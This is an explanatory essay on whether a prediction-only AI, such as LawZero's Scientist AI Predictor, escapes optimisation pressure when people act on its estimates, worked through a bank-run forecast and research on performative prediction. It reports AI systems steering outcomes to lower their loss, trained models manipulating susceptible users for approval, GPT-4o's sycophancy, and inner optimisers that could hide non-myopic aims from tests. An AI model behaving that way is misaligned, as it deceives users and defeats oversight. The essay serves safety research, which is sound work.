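# Can an AI that only estimates stay free of optimisation pressure when other systems act on its estimates?

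## The estimator, its users and four routes for optimisation pressure

An estimator is a component that returns probabilities or values for questions put to it and never selects an action. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation LawZero, gives a minimal example in which the input is the sentence "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. Any person, program or institution that acts on the output is a downstream system. For example, a person may cancel a parade because of the estimate, or a program may reroute aircraft. Several proposals for safe advanced AI depend on keeping the estimator separate from downstream systems. However, the results of downstream actions can feed back into the estimator, or can depend on exactly where the estimator is wrong.

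Developers usually train an estimator by scoring its answers against outcomes they already know. A common score is the log loss: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the estimator gave to what in fact happened. With an estimate of 0.05 for rain, a dry day costs −ln 0.95, about 0.05, and a wet one costs −ln 0.05, about 3.0. If the true probability of rain is q and the estimate is p, the average cost is

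L(p, q) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

For any fixed q, the expected penalty is lowest at p = q. If the true probability of rain is 0.05, an estimate of 0.05 has an average penalty of 0.20, compared with 0.29 for a vaguer estimate of 0.20 and 0.24 for an overconfident estimate of 0.01. The score therefore favours the true probability as long as q does not depend on p. This condition holds for rain, but not for the failure of a bank whose depositors read the forecast, because the forecast can affect whether they withdraw their money.

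### Why a system that only predicts looks safer

People hope that estimators will be safer than agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capable agent is likely to adopt self-preservation and power as subgoals, even when its assigned goal looks harmless, because both help with nearly any goal. The paper adds that strong optimisation can turn a small ambiguity in the wording of a goal into a disaster. A system without goals would have no reason to seek self-preservation or power. It could still be badly wrong about the world, but its mistakes would not work together towards a goal. This argument is only as strong as the assurance that training has not given the system a goal.

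The idea has taken several forms. An oracle AI answers questions and has no other means of affecting the world. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe older oracle research as an attempt to contain an existing, fully formed superintelligence. They would prefer to train the system so that it is unlikely to form preferences in the first place. Tool AI works out an answer and displays it, as a route planner displays a route, and leaves the user to decide whether to follow it. Researchers have long disputed whether a capable tool would stay a tool. Scientist AI, LawZero's proposal, centres on an estimator called the Predictor, which developers would train to explain a fixed body of evidence without regard to what its predictions bring about. The 2025 paper foresees people and other systems relying on the Predictor's estimates,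 with human scientists using it to speed up their work and developers using it to check the actions that AI agents propose.

### What counts as optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is any process that selects estimators, answers or queries by the outcomes they lead to rather than by fit to evidence. Training on a fixed record of past weather is a kind of optimisation, but it does not count as optimisation pressure because nothing the estimator returns can alter the record. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues use the phrase for one important instance. Suppose developers deploy several saved versions of an estimator, measure the error in each one's forecasts, and keep the version with the smallest error. Their only criterion is accuracy, but a version whose forecasts made events more predictable will also score well, so the selection favours influence over events as well as knowledge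 of them.

An estimator can still predict consequences, including those of publishing its own estimates. Bengio and colleagues distinguish forecasting what an action will lead to from biasing a forecast to bring something about. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also has to predict Brazil's result. He can make sure he is right by forecasting defeat and then throwing the game. Knowing how his play affects the match is harmless in itself, and a good forecaster would need that knowledge. The danger comes from rewarding him for being right. Similarly, estimating how likely a bank run is if newspapers print a certain figure is ordinary prediction. Optimisation pressure arises once a training process keeps or discards estimators according to whether the run took place.

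The word "optimisation" covers two different activities, and the difference affects where pressure can enter. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, which is how small a target a process hits in a space of possibilities, and then distinguishes processes by the kind of space they work in. In a selection process, such as simulated annealing, every possibility is available to try. The algorithm constructs candidates one after another, receives a score for each, and outputs a single choice. Earlier trials do not alter the worth of later ones, and only the final output matters. A control process is like a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and actuators. It flies one path, and every adjustment changes what it can do next.

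A chess program does both selection and control. Its moves in the game are final, which makes it a controller, but it picks each move by searching through many continuations in its model of the game. Demski likens the difference here to that between map and territory. The inner search succeeds when it finds options that score highly in the model, whereas the controller succeeds only if things go well in the world. He offers selection and control as clusters, not strict definitions, and gives the multi-armed bandit problem as a case that blurs the line. In this problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines whose payouts he does not know. As in selection, earlier pulls do not change what a machine will pay later, but Demski counts the problem as control because the gambler has to accept the result of every pull.

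Training an estimator is selection. Publishing a forecast is closer to control, since a forecaster who has told depositors 0.95 cannot go back and publish 0.30 instead. A downstream system that asks an estimator ten thousand questions so it can act on the most promising answer runs its own selection process, with the estimator supplying the scores.

Estimation itself may not be optimisation in either sense. Demski has remarked that Bayesian updating is proportional response and doesn't really maximise anything. Suppose a bank is sound with probability 0.8 and insolvent with probability 0.2, and that a sound bank files its accounts late with probability 0.2 and an insolvent one with probability 0.6. If the accounts come late, Bayes's rule multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.16 and 0.12, and rescales these to about 0.57 and 0.43. A maximiser would keep only "sound",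 whereas a Bayesian keeps both hypotheses, weighted by their priors and by how well they explain the evidence. The calculation doesn't depend on which hypothesis anyone would like to be true.

That only partly supports the hope for a pure estimator. Nobody can carry out exact Bayesian inference over a rich set of hypotheses, so developers would have to train a neural network to approximate it, and such training is a search guided by a loss. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, warn that a search through a rich enough space may find a candidate that is itself an optimiser, with an objective different from the one guiding the search. This optimiser would be a fault inside the estimator and could arise even if the estimator had no users, unlike optimisation pressure from downstream.

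### A public forecast that a bank will fail

A prediction is performative if announcing it changes the probability of what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Their example is a lender that judges an applicant likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) cites an epidemic forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and then looks mistaken, largely because people acted on it.

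Suppose, then, that an office publishes a forecast p that a certain bank will fail within the year. Depositors read it. A low figure keeps their money where it is, a high one sends them to withdraw it, and withdrawals can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived. The reaction function g gives the true probability of failure once p is public. For the sake of the example, let it be

g(p) = p − 0.9(p − 0.3)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.95).

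| Published forecast p | True probability g(p) | Difference g(p) − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.154 | +0.154 |
| 0.10 | 0.177 | +0.077 |
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.440 | −0.010 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.814 | +0.014 |
| 0.95 | 0.950 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.987 | −0.013 |

A self-consistent answer is an estimate that is still correct after it is announced, so that g(p) = p. Here this requires the product of the three brackets to be zero, which happens only at 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95. The bank fails with probability 0.30 if the office publishes 0.30, and with probability 0.95 if it publishes 0.95. Complete evidence about the bank's loans and its depositors' habits would determine g, but not which of the three figures to publish.

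Bengio and colleagues include the same condition in their 2026 design: a released value should equal the estimator's prediction given that this value is released. They note that several such values may exist, or none. At least one always exists if the predicted probability changes continuously with the released value, so there can be none only if the probability jumps. For example, suppose a regulator rescues the bank whenever the forecast reaches 0.5, so that the probability of failure is 0.8 for forecasts below 0.5 and 0.1 for all others. Any forecast the office publishes will then be wrong.

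The self-consistent answers differ in whether small errors near them shrink or grow. Suppose the office publishes a figure each week, works out the true probability that results, and publishes that probability the next week. Near a self-consistent answer, each round multiplies a small error by roughly the slope of g there. The slope is about 0.82 at 0.30 and about 0.80 at 0.95, so errors shrink and both answers are stable. At 0.60 it is about 1.09, so errors grow. An office that starts from 0.59 drifts down to 0.30, and one that starts from 0.61 drifts up to 0.95, though neither has any view on whether the bank ought to fail. Perdomo and colleagues use "performatively stable" in another sense, for a model that would not change if it were retrained on the data it induces. All three answers, including 0.60, are stable in that sense.

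Accuracy checks would do little to reveal any of this, so a good record is poor evidence that a forecaster had no influence. Between 0.30 and 0.95, no published figure misses the true probability by more than 0.014. The problem also arises beyond the toy example. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape outcomes but whose predictions are still computationally indistinguishable from those outcomes, meaning that no efficient test can tell the two apart.

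The example also makes precise the distinction between fitting the map to the territory and fitting the territory to the map. Once the bank's fate depends on the forecast, the average log loss is L(p, g(p)). The forecast p affects this loss both as the estimate and, through its influence on depositors, as a cause of the outcome being estimated. A process that fits the map moves the estimate towards g(p) while taking g(p) as given, and it can settle at 0.30. A process that gets credit for both effects can do better. If the office publishes 0.25, the true probability of failure becomes 0.26, so the forecast is slightly wrong. The average loss still falls from 0.61 to 0.57, because the forecast has made the bank less likely to fail and its fate therefore easier to predict.

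Demski, in *Partial Agency* (2019), argues that ordinary supervised learning mostly adjusts a network's answers to fit the world, rather than training it to change the world to fit its answers. If a network answers one question slightly worse to make a later one much easier, training weakens the parts that produced the manipulation. The gain on the later question strengthens the parts that exploit it, which may be different. Manipulation therefore tends to die out, though it can survive when the same parts do both jobs. Reinforcement learning tracks how earlier behaviour helps later scores, so it can credit the manipulating parts for the later gain. Demski describes all this as very rough intuition. One commenter objected that training might still produce a model that aims at the recorded loss itself, for instance by overwriting the stored label. Another thought such an elaborate aim was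 unlikely to emerge by default.

### Four routes from use to pressure

Optimisation pressure can reach an estimator, or the use of its answers, by four routes: training on outcomes the estimator influenced, choice among self-consistent answers, downstream search for its errors, and inclusion in a larger system that pursues a goal. "Free of optimisation pressure" means something different in each case, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

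Training on outcomes that the estimator influenced needs a return path through which the results of acting on an estimate change the estimator. This is usually retraining. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a deployed model's predictions influence their environment, the environment generates new data, and the next round of training uses those data. In the bank's case, the office publishes 0.95, depositors run, the bank fails, and the next estimator learns how risky such banks are from a record that includes the failure. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point when the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data are not too sensitive to the model, but the stable point may be a poor one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for a stable point converge on the model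 with the highest loss on the data it induces. To avoid pressure through this route, the training process must not let the results of deployment determine which estimator is selected. Developers will find that hard to guarantee while also keeping the estimator up to date.

Even if nobody retrains anything, the office still has to publish 0.30, 0.60 or 0.95, or keep silent, and fit to evidence cannot decide between them. Something else must, such as a preference for calm, a rule in favour of the most confident figure, or the number from which last week's calculation started. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 design, leave the choice to the scaffold, the code around an estimator that decides which queries to ask and which answers to release, and they require the criteria to be explicit and open to audit. If the criterion is that banks should survive, the choice is optimisation pressure by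 definition, though most people would welcome it. A coin toss would be free of pressure but might ruin the bank. Freedom from optimisation pressure here means that no preference about outcomes affects the choice of answer, and it is far from clear that anyone should want that.

A frozen estimator whose answers stay private can still come under pressure through the questions it receives. Suppose an investor has a thousand plans for restructuring the bank, each of which actually leaves a 0.30 chance of failure. The estimator is right on average, but a little high on some plans and a little low on others. The investor asks about all of them and adopts the plan with the lowest estimate, which is the one whose risk the estimator understated most, though nobody meant to deceive anyone. A longer list would probably have contained a worse understatement. In Demski's terms, the investor selects a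 plan within the map, which here is the set of estimates, but has to live with the result in the territory. Better training can shrink the errors but can't control who searches through them, so the estimator in this case is free of pressure only if nobody chooses the queries, or which replies to act on, by how favourable the replies are. Few useful applications would strictly meet that standard, since people mostly consult estimators to choose between options.

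Turning an estimator into part of a goal-directed system takes very little code. A loop lists possible actions, queries the estimator for the probability of reaching the goal after each, carries out the action with the highest estimate, observes the result and starts again. Even if every estimate is honest, the loop is a controller with a search inside it, like the chess program. A speculator who has bet against the bank could run the loop with two possible actions, getting the office to publish 0.30 or getting it to publish 0.95. The estimator would correctly return 0.30 and 0.95 as the bank's chances of failing after each, and the loop would pick 0.95. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in 2026 that their guarantees concern goals that arise within the Predictor, and that a system containing the Predictor may be agentic even if the Predictor is not. An estimator can thus have a clean training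 history while the system around it optimises as hard as its search allows. Any claim of freedom from optimisation pressure therefore has to cover the combined system, and it is false for a system built to reach a goal.

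## Training on outcomes the estimator helped to cause

In the bank example, forecasts of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95 are all correct once the office has published them. The average log loss of a correct forecast depends only on how uncertain the outcome is, so it is about 0.61 at 0.30, 0.67 at 0.60 and 0.20 at 0.95, where failure is nearly certain and therefore easy to predict. Developers who keep the deployed estimator with the lowest average loss will therefore tend to keep one that forecast 0.95 and helped to cause its bank's failure.

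Log loss favours the more certain outcome, which happens to be ruin in this example. If the calm answer had been 0.03 instead of 0.30, its average loss would have been about 0.13, and the same selection would have favoured calm.

The forecast that scores best also overstates the bank's risk of failure. Average loss is lowest, at roughly 0.09, when the office publishes a figure of about 0.997. The true probability of failure is then about 0.985, so the office puts the bank's chance of survival at 0.3 per cent when it is really 1.5 per cent. The exaggeration makes the forecast slightly less accurate, but it scares off a few more depositors and so makes failure more certain, which lowers the average loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

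Differentiating the average loss with respect to the forecast separates the two effects:

dL/dp = (p − g(p)) / (p(1 − p)) + g′(p) ln((1 − p)/p).

The first term is the ordinary pressure towards the truth, and it is zero at any self-consistent answer. The second comes from the forecast's influence on the bank. It is about +0.70 at 0.30, where the office could reduce its loss by publishing a lower figure, and about −2.34 at 0.95, where it could do so by publishing a higher one. A training process that follows both terms will push both the forecast and the bank's outcome towards certainty.

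### Stable points, optimal points and retraining

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 claim that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true as long as the outcome responds to it continuously. Their argument dealt with a single published number, and Perdomo and colleagues extended the question to models that make separate predictions about many people.

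Let θ stand for a model's parameters. The distribution map D sends each θ to D(θ), the distribution of cases and outcomes that would follow if someone deployed that model. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model, while a performatively stable model only has to be the best fit to the data D(θ) that it helps to produce, with those data held fixed. For the office, θ is the published figure p, and the optimal p is about 0.997, which is not one of the three stable answers.

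Perdomo and colleagues show the gap between the stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model's forecast of heads is 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the coin. Under squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Take μ = ε = 0.2 and X = +1. The stable forecast is 0.75, which is correct. The optimal forecast is 0.83, although the true probability is only 0.77. The optimal forecast still has a lower average squared error, 0.183 against 0.188, because exaggerating the probability makes the coin less random.

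Retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here the sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution can move for a given change in the parameters, measured by the earth mover's distance (the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability mass). The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change, and the strong convexity γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

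For a single published probability scored by squared error, β equals γ, so the theorem requires the slope of the reaction function to stay below 1. The bank's reaction function fails this condition near 0.60, so the theorem does not guarantee a single stable point for the bank.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that dropping any one of their conditions can stop retraining from converging. With a linear loss, for instance, the parameter can jump between 1 and −1 forever, however weak its influence on the data. A similar cycle could plausibly occur in medicine. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, cite a finding that asthmatic patients had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia because hospitals had already been treating them more aggressively. If doctors relaxed that care because of the prediction, outcomes would worsen, and the next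 model would learn that asthma is dangerous. Doctors would then step up treatment again, and the model after that could repeat the original mistake.

If the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes with the data at a rate of at most L, the stable and optimal points are at most 2Lε/γ apart. Perdomo and colleagues count this closeness in favour of retraining, since a stable model then has nearly the lowest achievable risk. But the optimal point is the wrong target for an estimator that is supposed to be free of optimisation pressure, because a forecaster would reach it by giving up honesty to gain influence.

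Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk into two parts that correspond to these two ways of scoring well. If φ is the model in use now and θ a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first part is the new model's loss under present conditions, and reducing it is learning. The part in brackets is the change in loss that comes from moving the data, which the paper calls steering. Suppose the office currently publishes 0.30 and considers switching to 0.95. Under present conditions the new figure would have an average loss of 2.11, so learning alone would not lead to the switch. But publishing 0.95 would make depositors run, and the bank would probably fail, so steering lowers the loss by 1.91, to 0.20. A training process can credit the office with that reduction only if it scores 0.95 on what happens after 0.95 has been published.

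An outsider can confirm that a model is stable much more easily than that it is optimal. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that checking stability requires only data from the model's own deployment, whereas checking optimality also requires knowing how the world would have responded to every other model. This limits steering somewhat, because a process has to try the alternatives or model their effects before it can exploit them. But it also means that a bad stable point can go unnoticed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges their beliefs. If an office has settled at 0.95, its records won't show that 0.30 would also have been right.

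### Scoring rules that keep a forecast honest

The problem starts with the score, so a better scoring rule might fix it. Log loss and squared error are proper scoring rules, meaning that an honest report earns the best expected score when it cannot affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied how such rules behave when the report does affect the outcome. They call a report honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the report is out, that is, if it is self-consistent.

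Their first result is discouraging. For any smooth, strictly proper rule, if the reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably broad and smooth class, then with probability one no honest report short of complete certainty is also the best-scoring report. The derivative for the bank shows why. At a self-consistent answer its first term is zero, so the answer can score best only if the second term is also zero, which would be a coincidence.

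The errors can be sizeable. In one simulation with five possible outcomes and random linear reactions, Oesterheld and colleagues computed the report that scores best under squared error in 948 cases. That report was on average 0.100 away from the true distribution, and between 0.042 and 0.138 away in the middle half of cases. The simulation is a toy model, and nobody knows how closely real reactions resemble random matrices. But runaway feedback doesn't explain the errors, because the reactions in every case damped the forecast's influence instead of amplifying it.

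For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on how steeply the outcome responds to the report can use an exponential scoring rule to keep the best-scoring report as close to honest as desired. But this rule rewards accuracy very unevenly. With a maximum slope of 1 and an error limit of 0.01, the formula from Oesterheld and colleagues makes accuracy near 2/3 about 130,000 times as important as accuracy near 1/2, so a network trained on this score might learn almost nothing about even chances. They prove that every rule with a comparable guarantee has a version of this defect. With three or more outcomes, the approach fails because no proper scoring rule can push the worst-case error below a certain floor, which grows at least in proportion to the report's influence when that influence is small.

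Even a rule that secured honesty would reward some honest answers more than others. In the yes-or-no case, the best-scoring answer is always either the highest or the lowest self-consistent one. In a bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the self-consistent answers are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Log loss gives 0.6 the worst score and scores 0.1 and 0.9 equally because they are equally certain, although the difference between them would matter to depositors.

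Perdomo and colleagues suggest another adjustment, adding a quadratic penalty on the parameters so that retraining converges. Oesterheld and colleagues object that a penalised score is no longer proper, so it would reward misreporting even when the forecast has no influence on the outcome, as with tomorrow's rain.

Changing the procedure works better than changing the score. The forecaster holds the outcome probabilities fixed at whatever the last report produced, improves the report against them, and repeats. Retraining works this way, and so does gradient descent on data from the previous forecast. A prediction market with many small traders comes close, because no single trader moves the price enough to profit from influencing the event. Under suitable conditions, these methods all end at or near an honest report. When there are several honest reports, the one they reach depends on accidents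 such as the starting point, not on its score. This result depends on whether a given training method really does hold the outcomes fixed.

### Which training set-ups reveal the incentive

Krueger and colleagues tested this directly. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a learner's data that its own behaviour causes. A learner has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever doing so would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the training method would not teach the learner to cause the shift more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience. Otherwise it is revealed. A hidden incentive still exists, and the worry is that a harmless-looking change to the training method could reveal it while the loss function stays the same.

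They built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests, so that a learner would easily find an incentive once the method revealed it. The first is a forecasting task with two random quantities that both average zero. The best forecast for each is therefore zero, and a learner passes the test by forecasting zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. This manipulation adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now in return for a smaller error later.

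The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximise only its present reward, so it ought to defect every time. Persistent cooperation is a sign that training has reinforced actions for their effect on the learner's later rewards.

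Both tests began with ordinary gradient-based learning, then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning in which an outer process tunes an inner learning process. Many learners train side by side. After a set number of steps, the outer loop replaces the worst 20 per cent of learners with copies of the best 20 per cent, including their parameters, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

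| Training set-up | Incentive to shift the data | After context swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based learning alone | Almost never revealed | Not needed |
| Population-based outer loop | Often revealed, chiefly with large populations and short intervals | Close to the baseline, with up to 20% cooperation for 10 learners and one-step intervals |
| REINFORCE as the outer loop | Revealed when the interval exceeded one step | Much weaker |
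| Q-learning with no outer loop | Mostly cooperation in 10 of 30 runs | No runs with mostly cooperation |

The outer loop's longer time horizon partly explains this. A learner that gave up accuracy early in an interval is benefiting by the time the outer loop compares scores, so it survives and its parameters spread. The effect also appeared with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that adjusted the learners' parameters to raise their total reward over the interval, so it isn't specific to population-based training.

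That can't be the whole explanation, because population-based training failed even when it compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suspect that it also picked up a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to be receiving the reward for that earlier cooperation. They isolated this mechanism with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. They gave it no outer loop and set it to ignore future rewards, yet it still settled into cooperation in a third of its runs. The failures persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps, but they depended on a rigged start with one artificial memory and a fixed first state. Without that start, the learner always ended up defecting. The experiment therefore shows that the failure is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

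Context swapping, a proposed remedy, rotates learners through parallel copies of the environment. A learner that makes its environment more predictable is moved to another copy, so a different learner benefits. Manipulating the environment then no longer gives a learner an advantage over its rivals.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. Whenever it put an article at the top for one type of user, that type became more interested in the topic, and more or less likely to come back depending on how interested they already were. The researchers ran 20 trials with populations of 20 learners, and compared plain training with a version in which an outer loop copied the most accurate learners every ten steps.

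The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the user base and the users' interests drift faster, and the interests drifted further overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the platform. Higher accuracy might itself cause more drift, so comparing recommenders at equal accuracy is more informative. Those with the outer loop caused more drift than the others above 60 per cent accuracy and less below it, perhaps because only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

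The simulation had influence built in, so it can't be used to estimate how much real recommenders change people. It shows that a different selection step can increase the influence without changing the goal. The pattern appeared only when the user base started out roughly even and changed faster than individual tastes did.

Context swapping did not reduce the drift here. The copies of the environment diverged as their users changed, so a learner faced a different audience after each swap. Swapping mainly slowed the learners that had no outer loop. It works when the environments stay similar, and a deployed estimator can't rely on that. For example, an office that forecasts for Canadian banks would gain little from being swapped into Brazil.

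Developers who choose between estimators by their scores in deployment act as an outer optimisation loop, even if each estimator trained only on past records. This is why LawZero's requirement of consequence invariance covers selection as well as training updates.

### Predict-O-Matic and the protected predictor

In Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), people argue over whether a general-purpose forecasting machine will start making its own predictions come true. In later discussion, Demski distinguished several things people might mean by the machine going wrong. It might score worse on some questions in order to score better over the long run. It might treat each question separately and still give a self-fulfilling answer because that answer scores better. Or it might simply tend to give self-fulfilling answers, without any strategy.

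The bank could suffer any of these failures. An office might publish an alarming figure this week to make next year's banks easier to forecast, but only if earlier answers get credit for results on later questions. It might publish 0.95 because its forecasting loss this year will be lower at 0.95 than at 0.30. This requires only that the process score each answer by the outcome it leads to, so a short time horizon does not prevent it. Or the office might drift from 0.61 to 0.95 through its weekly corrections, which can happen without any reward for influence and without the office ever comparing the two losses.

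One reader argued that a machine which checks and adjusts its predictions in this way would rarely find a forecast that guarantees its own truth, but would often nudge events in the predicted direction. That seems right for most questions, because a change in the forecast rarely affects the outcome as much as it does in a bank run.

*The Credit Assignment Problem* (Demski, 2019) explains why training a system to predict is less likely to reward influence than training it to act. Credit assignment is the task of turning feedback into improvements. A forecaster who gave the bank a 0.30 chance of failing and then saw it fail knows to adjust upward, because a higher estimate would have been closer to what happened. Demski writes that prediction gets these directions of adjustment, or gradients, "for free". An investor who sold shares in March and had lost money by December doesn't know which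 of his trades was to blame or how he would have done with different ones.

Learning to act therefore relies on learning to predict. In a common design called actor-critic learning, a critic learns to predict how much reward will follow from the current situation. The actor, which chooses the actions, then shifts towards those followed by a rise in the critic's estimate, a direction it could not get from raw reward.

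This gives the larger agent a reason to shield its predictor. If the critic learned to rate the actor's actions favourably, it could report improvement whatever the actor did, and the actor would have nothing left to learn from. A myopic predictor, trained only to match what happens, therefore has to be protected within an agent that is not myopic. Demski calls this part of the essay conjectural and doubts that the arrangement would last, because an agent that has to be kept away from its own predictor might not build the same barrier into its successors.

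A commenter replied that he wants accurate beliefs just as he wants an accurate pocket calculator, so an agent with ordinary goals might willingly protect its predictor. This argument works for private beliefs, but less well when other people also use the estimates. A speculator who has bet against the bank wants accurate figures for himself but wants the depositors to see frightening ones, so he has a motive to corrupt an estimator that serves both.

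Policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes REINFORCE, are exceptions to the rule about gradients. They give every action credit for whatever reward came later, and rely on the errors averaging out over many similar situations. Demski grants that this makes learning possible without an explicit model, though it is noisy and assumes that such situations keep recurring. An estimator trained this way on the later results of its answers would get credit for steering those results.

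A safe training signal also doesn't determine what aims the trained system has. Demski points out in *Partial Agency* that an inner optimiser could give myopic answers throughout training and still have less myopic values. Krueger and colleagues' unit tests check what a training method rewards, so an estimator with hidden aims might still pass them.

### User approval as the returning outcome

Chat assistants provide the best-known evidence from deployed systems. They are usually trained on the user's approval of an answer rather than on the event the answer was about. Bengio and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to guide training, explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on evaluators' preferences. They treat sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as a present-day example of misalignment.

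Training a system on approval can reward it for learning which answers people already like, or for changing people so that they become easier to please. Krueger and colleagues warned about the second possibility in 2020. Either one puts optimisation pressure on a component meant to estimate what is true, because its answers are selected for approval rather than on the evidence. If nervous depositors give higher ratings to reassuring forecasts, an office trained on those ratings will learn to reassure them, whatever it knows about the bank's loans.

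People seem to reward answers that serve them badly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had participants discuss personal conflicts with an assistant. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers more highly and were more willing to use the assistant again. The researchers did not retrain a model on these ratings, but training on ratings like these would push the next model towards sycophancy.

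In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users into giving positive feedback. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible, the models still learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving acceptably with nearly everyone else, which an evaluation based on average behaviour could easily miss. Adding safety training, or using another language model to filter the training data, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Simulated users are cruder than real ones, so the experiment is better evidence that such training can teach manipulation than of how often it does so in commercial products.

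OpenAI met a version of this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which it released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once and published no separate test of each, we can't tell from its account how much of the effect came from the ratings.

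The account also describes how the model passed review. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, the people who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. User approval was therefore used twice, first as a reward during training and then as a reason to choose the new version over the old one. Removing the thumbs-up signal from the reward would not have changed the second use.

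## Training that ignores the consequences of predictions

The 2026 Scientist AI design by Bengio and colleagues is meant to exclude this kind of feedback. The Predictor learns only from a dataset that developers fix before training starts, and they must not let the results of deploying it affect how they train it or which version they keep. An office that used such a Predictor could still publish 0.95 and start a bank run, but training would not have favoured 0.95 because of the run.

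### One correct answer for each question

The Predictor Q receives a statement y and a context x, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. Its training target is a Bayesian posterior. Developers start from a prior P₀, which spreads probability over possible causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions. They then condition it on a dataset Dₙ of n observations:

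Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

For a given prior and dataset, each query has one correct answer, and the training loss J reaches zero only when Q gives that answer to every query. More training therefore brings the Predictor closer to the posterior Pₙ, which may be wrong if the data are misleading. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because its answers depend on the prior and the evidence, not on what those answers will cause.

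Each question about the bank has one answer, even though the bank's chance of failure depends on the forecast, because the design puts the forecast into the question. The office asks how likely the bank is to fail if the office publishes 0.30, and separately how likely it is to fail if the office publishes 0.95. The Predictor has to treat publication as an intervention, which means that the office sets the figure from outside the causal model. Normally a high forecast is a sign that the forecaster has seen bad loans. Under an intervention, the Predictor revises only its estimates of what happens next, such as withdrawals, and not its estimate of how bad the loans are.

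Most text records what people chose to say, so a system that learns to continue it also learns how people persuade, deceive and protect themselves. LawZero addresses this with contextualisation, which labels every record in the dataset as either a factual observation or a communication act. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements count as factual observations. Nearly everything else is labelled a communication act, with its source and date. If a bank's chairman said "Our deposits are safe" on 3 March, the dataset would record the fact that the chairman said so on that date, which is true even if the deposits are not safe.

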